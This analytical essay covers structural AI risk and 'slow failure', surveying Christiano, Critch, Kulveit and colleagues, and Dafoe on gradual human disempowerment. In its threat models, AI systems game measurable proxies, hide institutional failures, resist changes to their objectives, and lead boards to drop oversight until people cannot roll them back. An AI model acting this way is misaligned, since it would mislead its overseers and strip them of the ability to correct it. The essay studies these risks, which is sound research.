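# Structural AI risk and the division of work between governance and technical alignment research

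## The 2019 taxonomy and what slow failure means

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is harm that arises from the incentives and interactions of many actors, and that would still have happened if one person or system had been different. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, two political scientists, introduced the idea in February 2019, when most analysts sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse. Other writers have since applied it to slow failure, a gradual and possibly permanent loss of human influence over society as AI takes over decisions. Whether slow failure is a problem for engineers, social scientists or both depends partly on definitions and partly on who took it up after 2019.

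Technical alignment research, one of two candidate fields, is machine-learning and theoretical work on making AI systems pursue what people intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind does this work. Researchers try to oversee a model well, with help from AI where its outputs become too hard for people to judge. They use that oversight to train the model and look for tasks on which it needs more oversight. Because the training may fail, they also add monitoring and access controls, much as a company's security staff would for an untrusted insider. All of this work focuses on a model and the company that builds it.

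AI governance research deals with the norms, institutions and policies that shape how people build and use AI. Dafoe (2022) stresses that governance includes much more than acts of government, since norms and institutions emerge from all parts of society. In early 2019 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) was part of the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, with Dafoe as director and Zwetsloot as a research affiliate. By then it described its focus as the political challenges of "transformative AI", systems whose long-term effects might be as profound as the industrial revolution. GovAI grew out of a strategic research centre that dates from 2015, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Governing AI* (2018), and Dafoe at first directed it jointly with the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

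### The Lawfare essay

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) appeared on 11 February in Lawfare, a site on law and national security. It starts with the two categories that Zwetsloot and Dafoe found prevailing in the field, misuse risk and accident risk. Misuse risk covers unethical uses of AI. The clearest cases are malicious, such as faking a video for political disruption or turning a drone into a flying bomb. Accident risk covers systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. People who worried about misuse looked to experts in biotechnology and other fields with dual-use research, while people who worried about accidents looked to machine-learning scientists for systems that would be easier to interpret and less brittle.

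Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this useful but incomplete. They argue that both perspectives tend to look only at the last step of the causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policy then focuses on that step too, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. The chain is often much longer, so there are more opportunities to intervene.

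Their example is the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, the interlocking timetables of Europe's railways forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to cause and widen a war that resulted largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but the example only has to show that a technology can help cause a war even when nobody misuses it and it works as intended, and it does.

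Analysts from each perspective consider different counterfactuals. An analyst of misuse asks what if the malicious individual had had different motives or no access, and an analyst of accidents asks what if the engineer had been more patient or more competent. Both have in mind a single agent who could have substantially reduced the risk by acting differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations, a change in one agent's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the snow.

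Zwetsloot and Dafoe then ask about causes running in two directions. One is that AI can change the structure in which people act. Nuclear deterrence, for instance, depends on each state keeping weapons that would survive a first strike. If AI made it much easier to find hidden missiles and submarines, even a state with purely defensive aims would feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, and the war that followed could be fought without any AI system. They say it remains to be seen how plausible this scenario is. They also give the example of cyber operations, where AI may favour attackers, and mention monopolistic markets, labour displacement and the erosion of privacy.

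Structural pressures also affect how AI is built and used, including in cases that look like plain accidents. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concede that more or better engineers might have helped, but argue that the incentives also needed to change. Regulators and courts can change some incentives within a country, but no authority exists to do so between countries, which is why Zwetsloot and Dafoe call safety "not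 just a technical challenge but also a political one."

They recommended expanding the community that thinks about AI policy. Social scientists and historians should join the dual-use experts, machine-learning engineers and ethicists already in it, and should collaborate closely with technical experts. They also recommended spending more time on collective norms and institutions for AI, because unilateral action cannot deal with a risk that the whole situation produces. Technical work is needed for this too, because a norm needs some technical means of monitoring compliance.

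Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted more people involved, without asking anyone to leave or moving a problem from one field to another. But the community they wanted to expand was the policy community, and the main job they gave technical experts was to help social scientists understand the strategic properties of AI systems. They gave machine-learning researchers no structural problem to solve. A reader could easily misread the recommendations as saying that structural risk was policy work.

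The essay does not use the words "alignment" or "misalignment". By itself that is weak evidence, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe were writing for policy readers and their accident category covers a good part of what alignment researchers worry about. Perhaps more important, they supplied a way to analyse slow failure but did not describe it. None of their examples is a permanent loss of human influence over society, and they give the closest one, labour displacement, a few words.

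### Slow failure as an alignment story

The description came five weeks later from the technical side, when the alignment researcher Paul Christiano posted *What failure looks like* on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical alignment discussion, on 17 March 2019. The post describes what happens if people fail to solve "intent alignment", the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Christiano doubted the stock picture in which a powerful, malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. The first part of his alternative, "You get what you measure", is the earliest account discussed here that describes slow failure from beginning to end.

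The slow-failure scenario begins with a difference between tasks whose results are easy to measure and tasks whose results are not. Someone trying to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can test many strategies and keep those that work, because votes are easy to count. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether the help was good. Similarly, reducing reported crimes is easier to measure than preventing crime, and increasing wealth on paper is easier to measure than increasing real control over resources. Institutions already tend to pursue what they can measure. Machine learning widens the gap between the two kinds of task because it can search an enormous space of strategies for whatever scores best.

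People will therefore give AI systems proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they care about. These will work for a time, but eventually pursuing the proxies will no longer achieve the goals behind them. Companies that maximise profit will end up manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. Police forces that aim for fewer complaints and a greater reported sense of security will end up hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Legislators will produce convincing accounts of problems they have not solved. At first people will notice these failures and correct the proxies, but the system will grow too complex for humans to reason about. Automated trial and error will then take over the corrections, and it too will pursue something measurable.

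Competition keeps the process going. Christiano writes that some states may slow it down, but they will rapidly fall behind economically and militarily. Well-informed people will disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong, since for a while everyone really is getting richer. There may be no moment when most people agree that something has failed. People's hold on power weakens until they can no longer influence where their society is going.

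Christiano's second part describes systems that seek influence for its own sake and eventually cause a sudden breakdown. He saw no sharp distinction between the two parts. One commenter, Carl Shulman, complained that the phrasing misled readers into imagining a future without robot armies, when systems with badly aligned proxy goals could well end up controlling military force. So "slow" describes how people lose control, and the result could still be violent.

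The first part does not explain why people could not reverse course. Sam Clarke's *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020) proposes five mechanisms that could prevent them from doing so. The first is a collective action problem, in which each company or government does better in the short term by using the systems and loses influence if it abstains. Second, influential beneficiaries may capture the regulators. Third, people struggle to agree that there is a problem because the figures look good. Fourth, society comes to depend on AI and stops teaching people the skills to replace it. Fifth, the systems may resist changes to their objectives, because such changes would lower their scores.

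Clarke found a close precedent in the colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori tribe gained by selling land for guns, and tribes without guns suffered devastating losses in the Musket Wars, yet the sales left the Māori as a whole with less and less say over the country's future. He called such cases far from decisive evidence. Commenting on the post, Rohin Shah, later the first author of the Google DeepMind plan, said that he expected lock-in mainly because of dependency and resistance by the AI systems, with collective action, regulatory capture and ambiguity less important. Shah therefore gave competition less weight than Clarke did. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano took a view close to Shah's. He said that once AI systems do the work of 100 billion employees, people have no other way to get it done, and the systems could collectively stop them from rolling anything back.

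*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later forum post written with Jess Whittlestone, connects the two texts of early 2019. It lists the first part of Christiano's story among AI risks with structural causes, because competent and well-meaning people hand over control when they cannot otherwise stay competitive. The post also stresses that structure is primarily a perspective for examining any risk, including accidents and misuse. On that reading, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, and slow failure can be both structural and an alignment failure.

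### Narrow and broad misalignment

Whether slow failure counts as an alignment failure depends on how broadly "alignment" is defined. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a narrow definition, in which an AI system is misaligned when it knowingly acts against its developer's intent. They list structural risks separately, as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that could not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls. Dafoe is a co-author, and this definition is recognisably the test from the Lawfare essay, with the AI system added to the things one might change. Shah and colleagues do not claim that their categories are mutually exclusive, and they acknowledge that other researchers have used "alignment" more broadly. One broader use is "multi-multi alignment", Andrew Critch and David Krueger's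 term for the problem of many people or groups delegating to many AI systems at once. Most harms from failures of multi-multi alignment count as structural in the Google DeepMind scheme.

In the broad sense, misalignment means that AI systems, or the institutions that run on them, steer outcomes away from what people want, whether or not any system disobeys. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025), which gave slow failure its most widely known name, uses the word this way. It treats alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, where the system can be an economy, a culture or a state as well as an AI model. Voting and consumer choice help keep institutions roughly aligned, and so, less visibly, does the fact that institutions cannot function without human labour and thought. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has much less reason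 to represent its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages.

A policing system that lowers recorded crime by discouraging complaints is misaligned in the broad sense. Whether it is misaligned in the narrow sense depends on whether it knew that its developer did not want this. Shah and colleagues use "knowing" very broadly, to include even an "instinctive" bias that a model picked up in training, so many such systems would qualify. But if the developer built exactly what the police chief ordered, a tool to bring the recorded figures down, the system has not gone against anyone's instructions, and the failure lies in the order and the pressures behind it.

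Christiano and Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to these discussions, disagreed about where intent alignment stopped. When Wei Dai listed further scenarios in the comments on the 2019 post, Christiano placed AI-powered propaganda that makes people "effectively insane" outside the problem. He treated the merging of AI-run companies into one dominant economy as aggravating the risks he had described. Wei Dai thought the propaganda was an extreme case of getting what one measures and the merging economy was a separate problem. He then asked what anyone should do differently depending on the category, a question that also matters for dividing work between governance and technical alignment research.

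Usage also varies for slow failure. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and multi-agent, but describes it as small disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers catastrophe. Christiano's version of slow failure needs no such event. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique, presents gradual disempowerment as a recent class of scenario. The name is recent, but much of the story was published in March 2019. Writers also disagree about how bad the end state would be. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich while their share of economic influence shrinks, from an absolute form in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Clarke's list of possible outcomes ranges from slow extinction to a world better than the present one.

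### Three claims about what followed

The two 2019 texts suggest that policy researchers took the structural half of the subject and technical researchers took the rest. This simple history consists of three claims, each of which may be wrong.

One is that mainly governance groups took up the structural idea. This would be supported if the courses, research programmes and risk taxonomies that use the idea cluster in policy institutes. Technical teams or AI companies using it to choose their projects would count against the claim, while a passing citation would be weak evidence either way. GovAI's own use of the idea is poor evidence of uptake, since GovAI lists the Lawfare essay among its research. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thanked OpenAI for institutional support in the essay, but that is also little evidence of what OpenAI's researchers later did.

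Slow failure may also have had no technical owner, meaning no research team or programme with a stated remit, staff and methods for reducing it. Safety plans that name the problem and set it aside would be evidence for this, as would researchers' reports that nobody around them worked on it. A single programme of this kind, running well before 2025, would refute the claim in its strict form, while scattered papers would only weaken it. Clarke's post describes work that is hard to classify. He spent about 70 hours on the problem, mostly during a summer fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute, which is serious work but not a programme. Even if no programme existed, the 2019 taxonomy need not have been the cause, because researchers may have avoided a problem they didn't know how to turn into experiments.

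The remaining claim is that governance work did not treat slow failure as misalignment. This is nearly true by definition in the narrow sense of misalignment, at least where every system does what its developer intended, so only the broad sense gives a fair test. Governance texts would support the claim if they explained the loss of human influence purely through competition, and would count against it if they connected that loss to systems or institutions drifting from what people want, even without using the word "alignment".

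## Conceptual arguments on whether slow failure is misalignment

Researchers who accept similar accounts of slow failure disagree about what goes wrong. Paul Christiano thinks the AI systems involved are misaligned, and that better alignment would largely prevent the failure. Andrew Critch thinks people could lose control even to AI systems that mostly follow instructions, because companies and countries fail to agree on slowing down. Kulveit and colleagues think the economy, the culture and the state also gradually become misaligned. On each view, technical research could address a different part of slow failure.

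### The production web

Critch, an AI researcher, posted *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* on 31 March 2021. "Multipolar" refers to a world with several AI-enabled powers instead of one. In his main story, technology companies sell software that analyses a firm's cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all their work. Firms that don't adopt it fall behind their competitors, so automation spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes includes the chief executive's job.

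Mostly automated firms in materials, construction and utilities then begin trading with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Former employees have generous retirement packages and everybody enjoys cheap goods, so it is hard to convince a court that anyone has been harmed. Board members cannot tell whether their firms serve people or merely appease them. By the time people are sure, they depend too heavily on the firms to stop them, and the firms use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until nobody can survive.

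Critch retells the story with some details changed. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up with the new firms, and governments demand detailed reports from both. Some countries attract the firms with looser rules and their economies boom, while stricter countries either relax their own rules or fall behind. The ending is the same each time. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends towards one outcome whichever actors carry out the steps. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people take the lead, anyone who wanders off rejoins, and it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than one member's. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept, commented as tkgilbert that roles such as producer and consumer, and whether the market has monopolies, unions or captured regulators,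 explain the outcome better than the choices of particular firms.

Critch counts Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural risk as a similar perspective, but thinks they paid too little attention to whatever keeps such a process going. In the production web, that is competitive pressure to produce, which works like a control loop. A firm that refuses to automate loses its market to one that automates. This usefully adds to the 2019 essay a reason why changing one actor's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. A later reviewer admired Critch's post but doubted the assumption, behind nearly all its stories, that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object.

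Critch treated some of this as technical work. He proposed giving every agent strong preferences against pushing people aside, and reducing competitive pressure by designing more cooperative ways for firms to interact. He thought both were valuable and "arguably necessary". But he complained that researchers in the humanities and social sciences were finding most of these risks, while hardly anyone who thought technically about existential risk also thought technically about multi-agent processes. His main exception was a paper on cooperative AI by Dafoe and several DeepMind researchers who specialised in multi-agent learning. His complaint is one participant's impression and isn't based on a count, but it supports the claim that mainly governance groups took up the structural idea.

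### Many people delegating to many systems

Critch had already set out a technical agenda of this kind with David Krueger in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020). They sort research by how many people or groups delegate a task and how many AI systems receive it. "Single/single" delegation involves one of each, and they question whether research on it is enough. "Multi/multi" delegation involves many of both, which is the situation that "multi-multi alignment" refers to. The risks they consider include human enfeeblement, and unemployment as a slippery slope towards extinction. They list at least 29 research directions, including "human-compatible equilibria" under multi/multi delegation. An equilibrium is a stable pattern of behaviour that no party would gain by abandoning on its own.

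In the comments on the 2021 post, Critch said it called for research on multi-agent learning, fairness, transparency and social choice (the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision). He would not call any of this alignment research, although he didn't mind if others did. So by his definitions, researchers outside the alignment field could have been responsible for technical work on slow failure, and a search limited to alignment teams may miss them.

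### Whether the firms in the story are misaligned

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that the AI systems in Critch's stories were misaligned in the ordinary way, since they did not serve the people who owned them. Christiano developed the objection, asking why a firm aligned with its shareholders would pursue maximum production. He argued that an aligned firm would also automate, trade with other automated firms and grow about as fast as possible, but would then use the proceeds as its shareholders wished. An aligned chief executive who saw disaster coming would tell the board. If food and oxygen ran short, aligned systems would put as much effort into securing them as into building factories. Christiano concluded that the systems in the story know they could do much better for their owners and do not care.

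Critch replied with an account of how company boards might gradually lose control of automated chief executives. At first, each board meets with its system regularly and corrects it. The board finds that the meetings slow the firm down, so it tells the system to act without them, even after the system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards fail to reach an agreement. The systems follow instructions throughout. Critch thinks of alignment as a matter of degree, and he warned against treating "almost aligned" as "aligned" because small gaps compound, just as multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives a number very close to zero.

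Christiano considered this a central case of misalignment, since alignment researchers are trying to prevent systems that keep the board content with each decision while moving ever further from what the board really wants. The dispute is partly about the word "misalignment", but another commenter identified a factual question in it, namely how much work the check-ins take. If a small team could correct the system in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, and firms drop the checks because of competition. If the checks take a large part of the effort that went into training the system, alignment was never solved.

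Christiano's objection is hard to answer for the end of Critch's story, since a system that lets its shareholders suffocate is seriously misaligned. The objection is weaker for the beginning, where boards knowingly give up checks they would rather keep. An aligned system would warn them, as Critch's does, but they would still face competition.

Critch then offered a version in which the AI systems are obedient and the problem comes from some of the people. Two rival cultures both want to preserve human values. Inside one of them, a group that cares more about efficiency gains influence too gradually to alarm the leaders, and its AI systems do what the group wants. That culture pulls ahead, so its rival lets a similar group grow to keep up. Christiano asked why such people should win, since those who care about human flourishing can also save and invest if they want influence later. He estimated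 that if everyone else saves 99% of their income and one person saves 95%, that person's share of the world falls by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. In a simple model where wealth grows in proportion to saving, the loss is closer to a third, which helps his case.

Critch answered that the rival culture would copy or invest in the efficient group, and that groups with simple shared aims coordinate better than groups with mixed ones. Christiano did not see how this would work in practice. He argued that an American manufacturer that freely shared its know-how with Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold it, so competition would not favour sharing. Critch said he would try to clear up the confusions in another post. He explained why boards might give up control, but did not convincingly explain why systems or groups devoted to production would cooperate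 better than their owners.

Another commenter pointed to a simpler gap, which is that shareholders want more than a high share price. A company can raise its share price by polluting the air its shareholders breathe, or by ruining another company whose shares they also hold. An AI system that obeyed an order to maximise share value could therefore harm every owner. Such a system would be aligned under Google DeepMind's narrow definition of misalignment. Christiano's standard is higher, because he asks whether the system does what its owners want on reflection, and a good adviser would presumably question the order.

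### Whether governments would step in

Carl Shulman thought that if AI were reasonably well aligned, governments would prevent Critch's scenarios. By his figures, the United States, its main allies and China produce about two fifths of the world's output and account for an even larger share of its AI and computing. If their AI advisers did not lie to them, leaders would learn that unregulated competition was about to kill everyone, including them, and there are few enough powers for them to bargain. These governments have regulated companies over much smaller dangers, and they have so far avoided a nuclear war. On this view, competition matters mostly because it leads people to give badly aligned systems too much freedom. Shulman thought it possible but unlikely that the United States and China would wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers.

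Critch was less confident. He gave at least a 10% chance to a race between cultures this century in which each gradually gives up control of its technology until humanity dies out, and at most about 3% to a single power taking over the world. These are personal estimates without a published model. Shulman's argument is also stronger for extinction than for milder forms of slow failure. Leaders have a strong reason to prevent their own deaths, but less reason to stop ordinary citizens from gradually losing influence while their country gets richer.

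Rohin Shah, summarising the post for his newsletter, thought the story would not be very plausible without both a failure of alignment and a failure of coordination. Critch agreed, and told Christiano that the problem was a failure to cooperate on alignment. By then the two mostly disagreed about where one more researcher would do the most good. Christiano favoured alignment because few people were working on it, research fields take time to grow, and customers may be satisfied with systems that only appear to do a good job. Critch expected technology companies to pay for systems that did what the companies wanted, so he preferred that newcomers work on bargaining and cooperation. Shah leaned towards alignment for technical researchers, but thought a researcher's own interest in the topic mattered more.

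This agreement counts against a clean division between governance and technical alignment research. Critch, the main defender of the coordination view, wanted technical researchers to work on coordination. Christiano and Shulman, who defended the alignment view, accepted that competition makes misalignment more dangerous.

### An invented example with ten firms

A small invented example separates some of these claims. Ten firms start at the same size. People continue to run one of them, and it grows by 2% a year. The other nine delegate their decisions to AI systems. Suppose first that these systems partly chase a proxy, such as sales that customers later cancel, and that the nine firms grow by 9% a year. Now suppose instead that the systems serve their owners perfectly, the waste disappears and the nine grow by 12%. If *g* is the growth rate of the nine firms, the human-run firm's share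 of the total after *t* years is:

1.02^*t* ÷ (1.02^*t* + 9 × (1 + *g*)^*t*)

The share starts at 10%. After 30 years it falls to about 1.5% if the AI systems pursue a proxy and to about 0.7% if they serve their owners perfectly. With perfect service, it reaches 1.5% after about 21 years. Better obedience makes delegation more profitable, so it can speed up the displacement of human decision-makers. But most of the fall happens in both cases, because even the flawed systems grow much faster than people can manage.

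The comparison depends on the assumption that chasing a proxy wastes money. If the proxy were growth itself, a misaligned firm might pay its owners nothing, reinvest everything and grow by 14% a year. The human-run firm would then end up with about 0.4%. In that case better alignment would slow displacement, since owners would withdraw and spend some of the money.

A shrinking share for the human-run firm also doesn't show that people have lost control. People still own the other nine firms, and if the AI systems serve them perfectly, they receive whatever those firms earn. Christiano's calculation about saving concerns owners like these, who can spend a little on things they value and keep most of their influence. The large gap in growth rates in the example applies to firms that keep human decision-makers. Preserving human values may therefore cost owners little, even if hiring people to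 make the decisions would cost them a lot. It is still an open question whether owners can keep their property once they no longer decide anything.

Aligned advisers might help with that too. Nine honest AI executives could tell their boards where things were heading and propose a common limit, such as human approval for large decisions. The example excludes such a deal because it assumes fixed growth rates. It shows only that obedience alone gives firms no reason to slow down.

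### Institutions that need people

The ten-firm example also leaves out everyone who owns no shares. These people are central to Kulveit and colleagues' argument that the economy, the state and culture have served people largely because they depend on them. This dependence may matter more than votes or consumer choices, and it is easy to overlook because nobody has lived without it.

Wages help keep the economy producing what people want. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century. A customer can reliably buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and because the customer earns money from other work. If AI takes over the work, workers no longer receive most of the money, and firms produce for whoever does. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues plot, wages rise at first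 as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them, so early wage growth could be misleading.

States have needed citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave rulers a reason to educate them and often to extend their rights. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse or rebel. Ideas have needed human minds to spread, so a belief that destroyed the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that produce and pass on ideas among themselves would remove that limit, which restrained the worst cases even though it was never a reliable protection.

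These changes can also reinforce one another. Firms that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on influencing policy and public opinion, and then replace more workers. This could make it harder for people to use the state to protect their place in the economy. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI system with its designer's intentions is not enough, but they do not assume that every system is obedient. They also expect AI to pursue existing bad incentives more effectively than people do, which is close to the first part of Christiano's story.

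This account answers part of Christiano's objection to Critch, in which he asked how aligned firms could end up failing their shareholders. However well aligned AI executives are with their shareholders, none of them works for a cleaner who owns no shares. Christiano did point out that taxes usually move a good deal of wealth from people who save a lot to people who save little. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that the state collects and spends those taxes partly because it needs the people who benefit. If it no longer needs them, the transfers depend on law, habit and goodwill.

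The argument is weakest on how long law, habit and goodwill would protect people's rights. The historical evidence suggests that rulers often gave rights to people when they needed those people's work, but we can't infer from this how quickly rulers would take the rights away once the need had gone. Constitutions and elections might hold for generations, but no society has tested this with AI.

The word "misaligned" also arguably adds little if it covers every institution that fails to give people what they want. Kulveit and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by proposing that institutions serve people less well as they need people less, which researchers could in principle test. This mechanism gives the phrase "misaligned institutions" some content, but the argument would lose little if the phrase were "institutions that no longer need people". Someone who reserves "alignment" for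 AI systems could accept the whole argument and classify it as political economy.

Krueger co-wrote both *ARCHES* and the gradual disempowerment paper, and the two fit together fairly well. Critch explains why nobody stops handing decisions to AI, and Kulveit and colleagues explain why people may have too little leverage to take those decisions back.

### Causes, categories and blame

Some of the disagreement goes away if slow failure can have more than one kind of cause. Clarke and Whittlestone took this view in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, published in January 2022. They call slow stories like Christiano's "alignment failure stories" but also list them under structural causes. They regard Critch's agent-agnostic processes as essentially the same idea as the avalanche in the 2019 essay. They advise asking how much changing incentives would reduce a given risk, compared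 with other measures.

That question is useful for dividing up work, but nobody in these exchanges produced the numbers to answer it. One of the two authors later commented that even this scheme now seemed needlessly abstract. Things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often all at once, and it is unclear what it means for a case to be "mostly" one of them.

Krueger (2023) was more combative in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. He thought that the large majority of existential risk from AI was structural, "like climate change", and was dismayed that so few people in AI safety agreed. He argued that "accident" suggests nobody could have foreseen the harm, even though developers knew of the risk and did not take it seriously enough. He also thought "misuse" wrongly suggests a villain, since almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people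 will accept some risk to others for a large benefit to themselves. He later explained that he objected less to the words themselves than to making people choose between them.

Shah replied that people can call something an accident and still blame someone for it, as they blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. "Structural" sounded to him much more like a claim that the situation was at fault and no particular person or organisation had done wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still thought "structural" often described reality better, because talk of accidents leads people to think that developers only need to be more careful, when incentives push them to be less careful.

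Shah's worry also applies to the standard definition of structural risk. People can be responsible for a harm even if changing one person's behaviour would not have prevented it, but the definition could lead readers to think otherwise. Every board in Critch's story chose to drop its checks, and each could have known what would happen if they all did. A company's safety team could also take "structural" to mean that the risk was another department's responsibility, although nobody in the discussion gave an example.

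Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, described a case in the same discussion that fits neither "accident" nor "misuse". Two countries at war each tell an AI system to help them win. Both systems do as their generals wish, and between them they kill everyone. Krueger thought it would be odd to say that the designers had intended this, since intentions leave a great deal unspecified. The case shows that obedient systems can jointly cause a disaster, but a war is sudden and violent, so it supports Critch's general point more than his story of slow failure. Another commenter, David Johnston, concluded that solving alignment deals with accidents but not with structural risk. Dealing with structural risk requires people to work out which actions are dangerous and stop others from taking them. AI might help with both tasks, but alignment would then be a means to that end.

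### What technical work could reach

If Christiano is right, technical alignment research could address most of slow failure. Researchers would have to build systems that pursue what their owners want rather than the closest measurable proxy, and that report bad news without being asked. Making alignment easier would also relieve some competitive pressure, because a firm would lose less by insisting on it. Governments would still have to deal with leaders who heard an honest warning and took the risk anyway.

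If Critch is right, solving alignment would let the competition continue and, in some conditions, as in the ten-firm example, speed it up. Technical researchers could still help people bargain by building tools for negotiation, studying how groups of AI systems behave together, and finding ways for firms to show one another that they are keeping an agreement. Critch mentioned smart contracts, agreements that run as computer code on a blockchain, as a mild existing example. Shulman doubted that research on multi-agent learning would help much, because aligned AI systems could do that research later, and the more important coordination problems arise earlier, between the people developing AI. Even with good tools, somebody has to make firms use them. Critch noted that antitrust law can obstruct an agreement between boards, and only governments can change that.

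If Kulveit and colleagues are right, technical work has a smaller but not trivial role. They call for ways to estimate how much influence people have lost and to better understand how large numbers of human and AI actors behave together. Good estimates would matter because rising incomes could hide the loss for years. AI systems that worked for ordinary citizens could also help them organise and bargain while they still had bargaining power. But no training method will make a state need its citizens' labour again. People without jobs or shares would need other sources of power, such as ownership, a claim on tax revenue or political rights that survive when the state can do without them. Kulveit and colleagues propose some ways to slow the process, but they say no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

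## What governance researchers wrote about slow failure

Allan Dafoe wrote about a form of slow failure before either of the 2019 texts. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda for the programme he directed at Oxford, lists the gradual loss of human values through competition as one of the catastrophic risks from AI. Governance researchers returned to the subject several times in the next few years. They mostly treated it as a social or political problem, although Dafoe later described parts of it as misalignment. The subject is much harder to find in GovAI's publications since 2022.

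Texts like these are good evidence of how their authors framed a problem but weaker evidence of who worked on it, because governance researchers also teach and advise, and authors rarely explain why they left something out.

### Value erosion in the 2018 agenda

Dafoe finished a first draft of the agenda in July 2017 and published it in August 2018, about six months before the Lawfare essay. It names four sources of catastrophic risk. Governments could use lie detection, surveillance and autonomous weapons to make totalitarian rule more robust. Great powers could fight a nuclear war because AI had given one of them a reason to strike first or made a crisis escalate faster than people could manage. Developers could build superhuman systems that were "not fully aligned with human values". Finally, even if humanity escaped all of these, it could suffer value erosion, in which everyone repeatedly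 faces a steep trade-off between pursuing what they ultimately value and adapting to the competition for power and wealth. For instance, a newspaper that valued careful reporting might have to replace its reporters with AI to match its rivals' prices.

Dafoe treated value erosion as separate from misalignment. He called the other risks "acute" and presented value erosion as possible even if people avoided them, including by aligning their AI systems. Critch defended a similar position in 2021. Value erosion differs somewhat from slow failure, though, because people could give up things they care about and still make the decisions.

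The agenda also separates governance from AI safety, which it treats as technical work on how people build AI. By that division, value erosion looks like governance work. But Dafoe thought governance mattered for misalignment too. Safety measures take time and resources, so he thought misaligned systems were a much greater risk if laboratories and countries were racing. He regarded all four risks as externalities, meaning harms that fall on people other than those who cause them, and thought good institutions could radically reduce them.

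The agenda devoted little space to value erosion. Its table of contents has three subsections on AI safety and others on inequality, surveillance, job displacement and race dynamics, but no heading mentions value erosion. A student choosing a topic from the contents page would not have come across it. This matters because GovAI says the agenda helped define the new field.

Technical researchers had a chance to notice the idea of value erosion. Dafoe thanked several of them for comments, conversations or related work, including the alignment researchers Jan Leike, Geoffrey Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky. This does not show that any of them discussed value erosion with him, but it makes it unlikely that the two fields divided up the work simply because they had no contact.

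### Three perspectives on AI

Dafoe explained his approach more fully in *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, a 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute. He wrote it mainly for people concerned with humanity's long-term future, many of whom had become interested in governance because they worried about superintelligence. He wanted them to also prepare for more conventional kinds of AI development, and described three perspectives on what advanced AI might be like.

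The superintelligence perspective focuses on an AI agent with abilities vastly greater than any human's. This perspective is most useful if progress is very fast, for example because AI systems rapidly improve themselves. Dafoe discusses alignment under this perspective as the need to make such an agent safe and aligned with human values, since it could threaten human control and survival. He writes that this challenge partly motivated the field of AI safety.

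The ecology perspective replaces the single agent with a diverse global population of AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations. One of Dafoe's examples is Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which machine agents push biological humans out of the economy without a superintelligence taking over in a single event.

The general-purpose-technology perspective compares AI with steam power, electricity and computers. In this view, even mundane AI could transform society by reducing workers' share of income, making repression cheaper or concentrating markets in fewer firms. Dafoe thought that most economists and policy analysts saw AI roughly this way.

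He connects structural risk with the ecology perspective and especially with the general-purpose-technology perspective. His example is the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change, although it is hard to find one person or group whose better behaviour would have prevented them. The engine is a better comparison for slow failure than the railway timetables in the Lawfare essay, because sprawl and climate change built up over decades while drivers got something they wanted.

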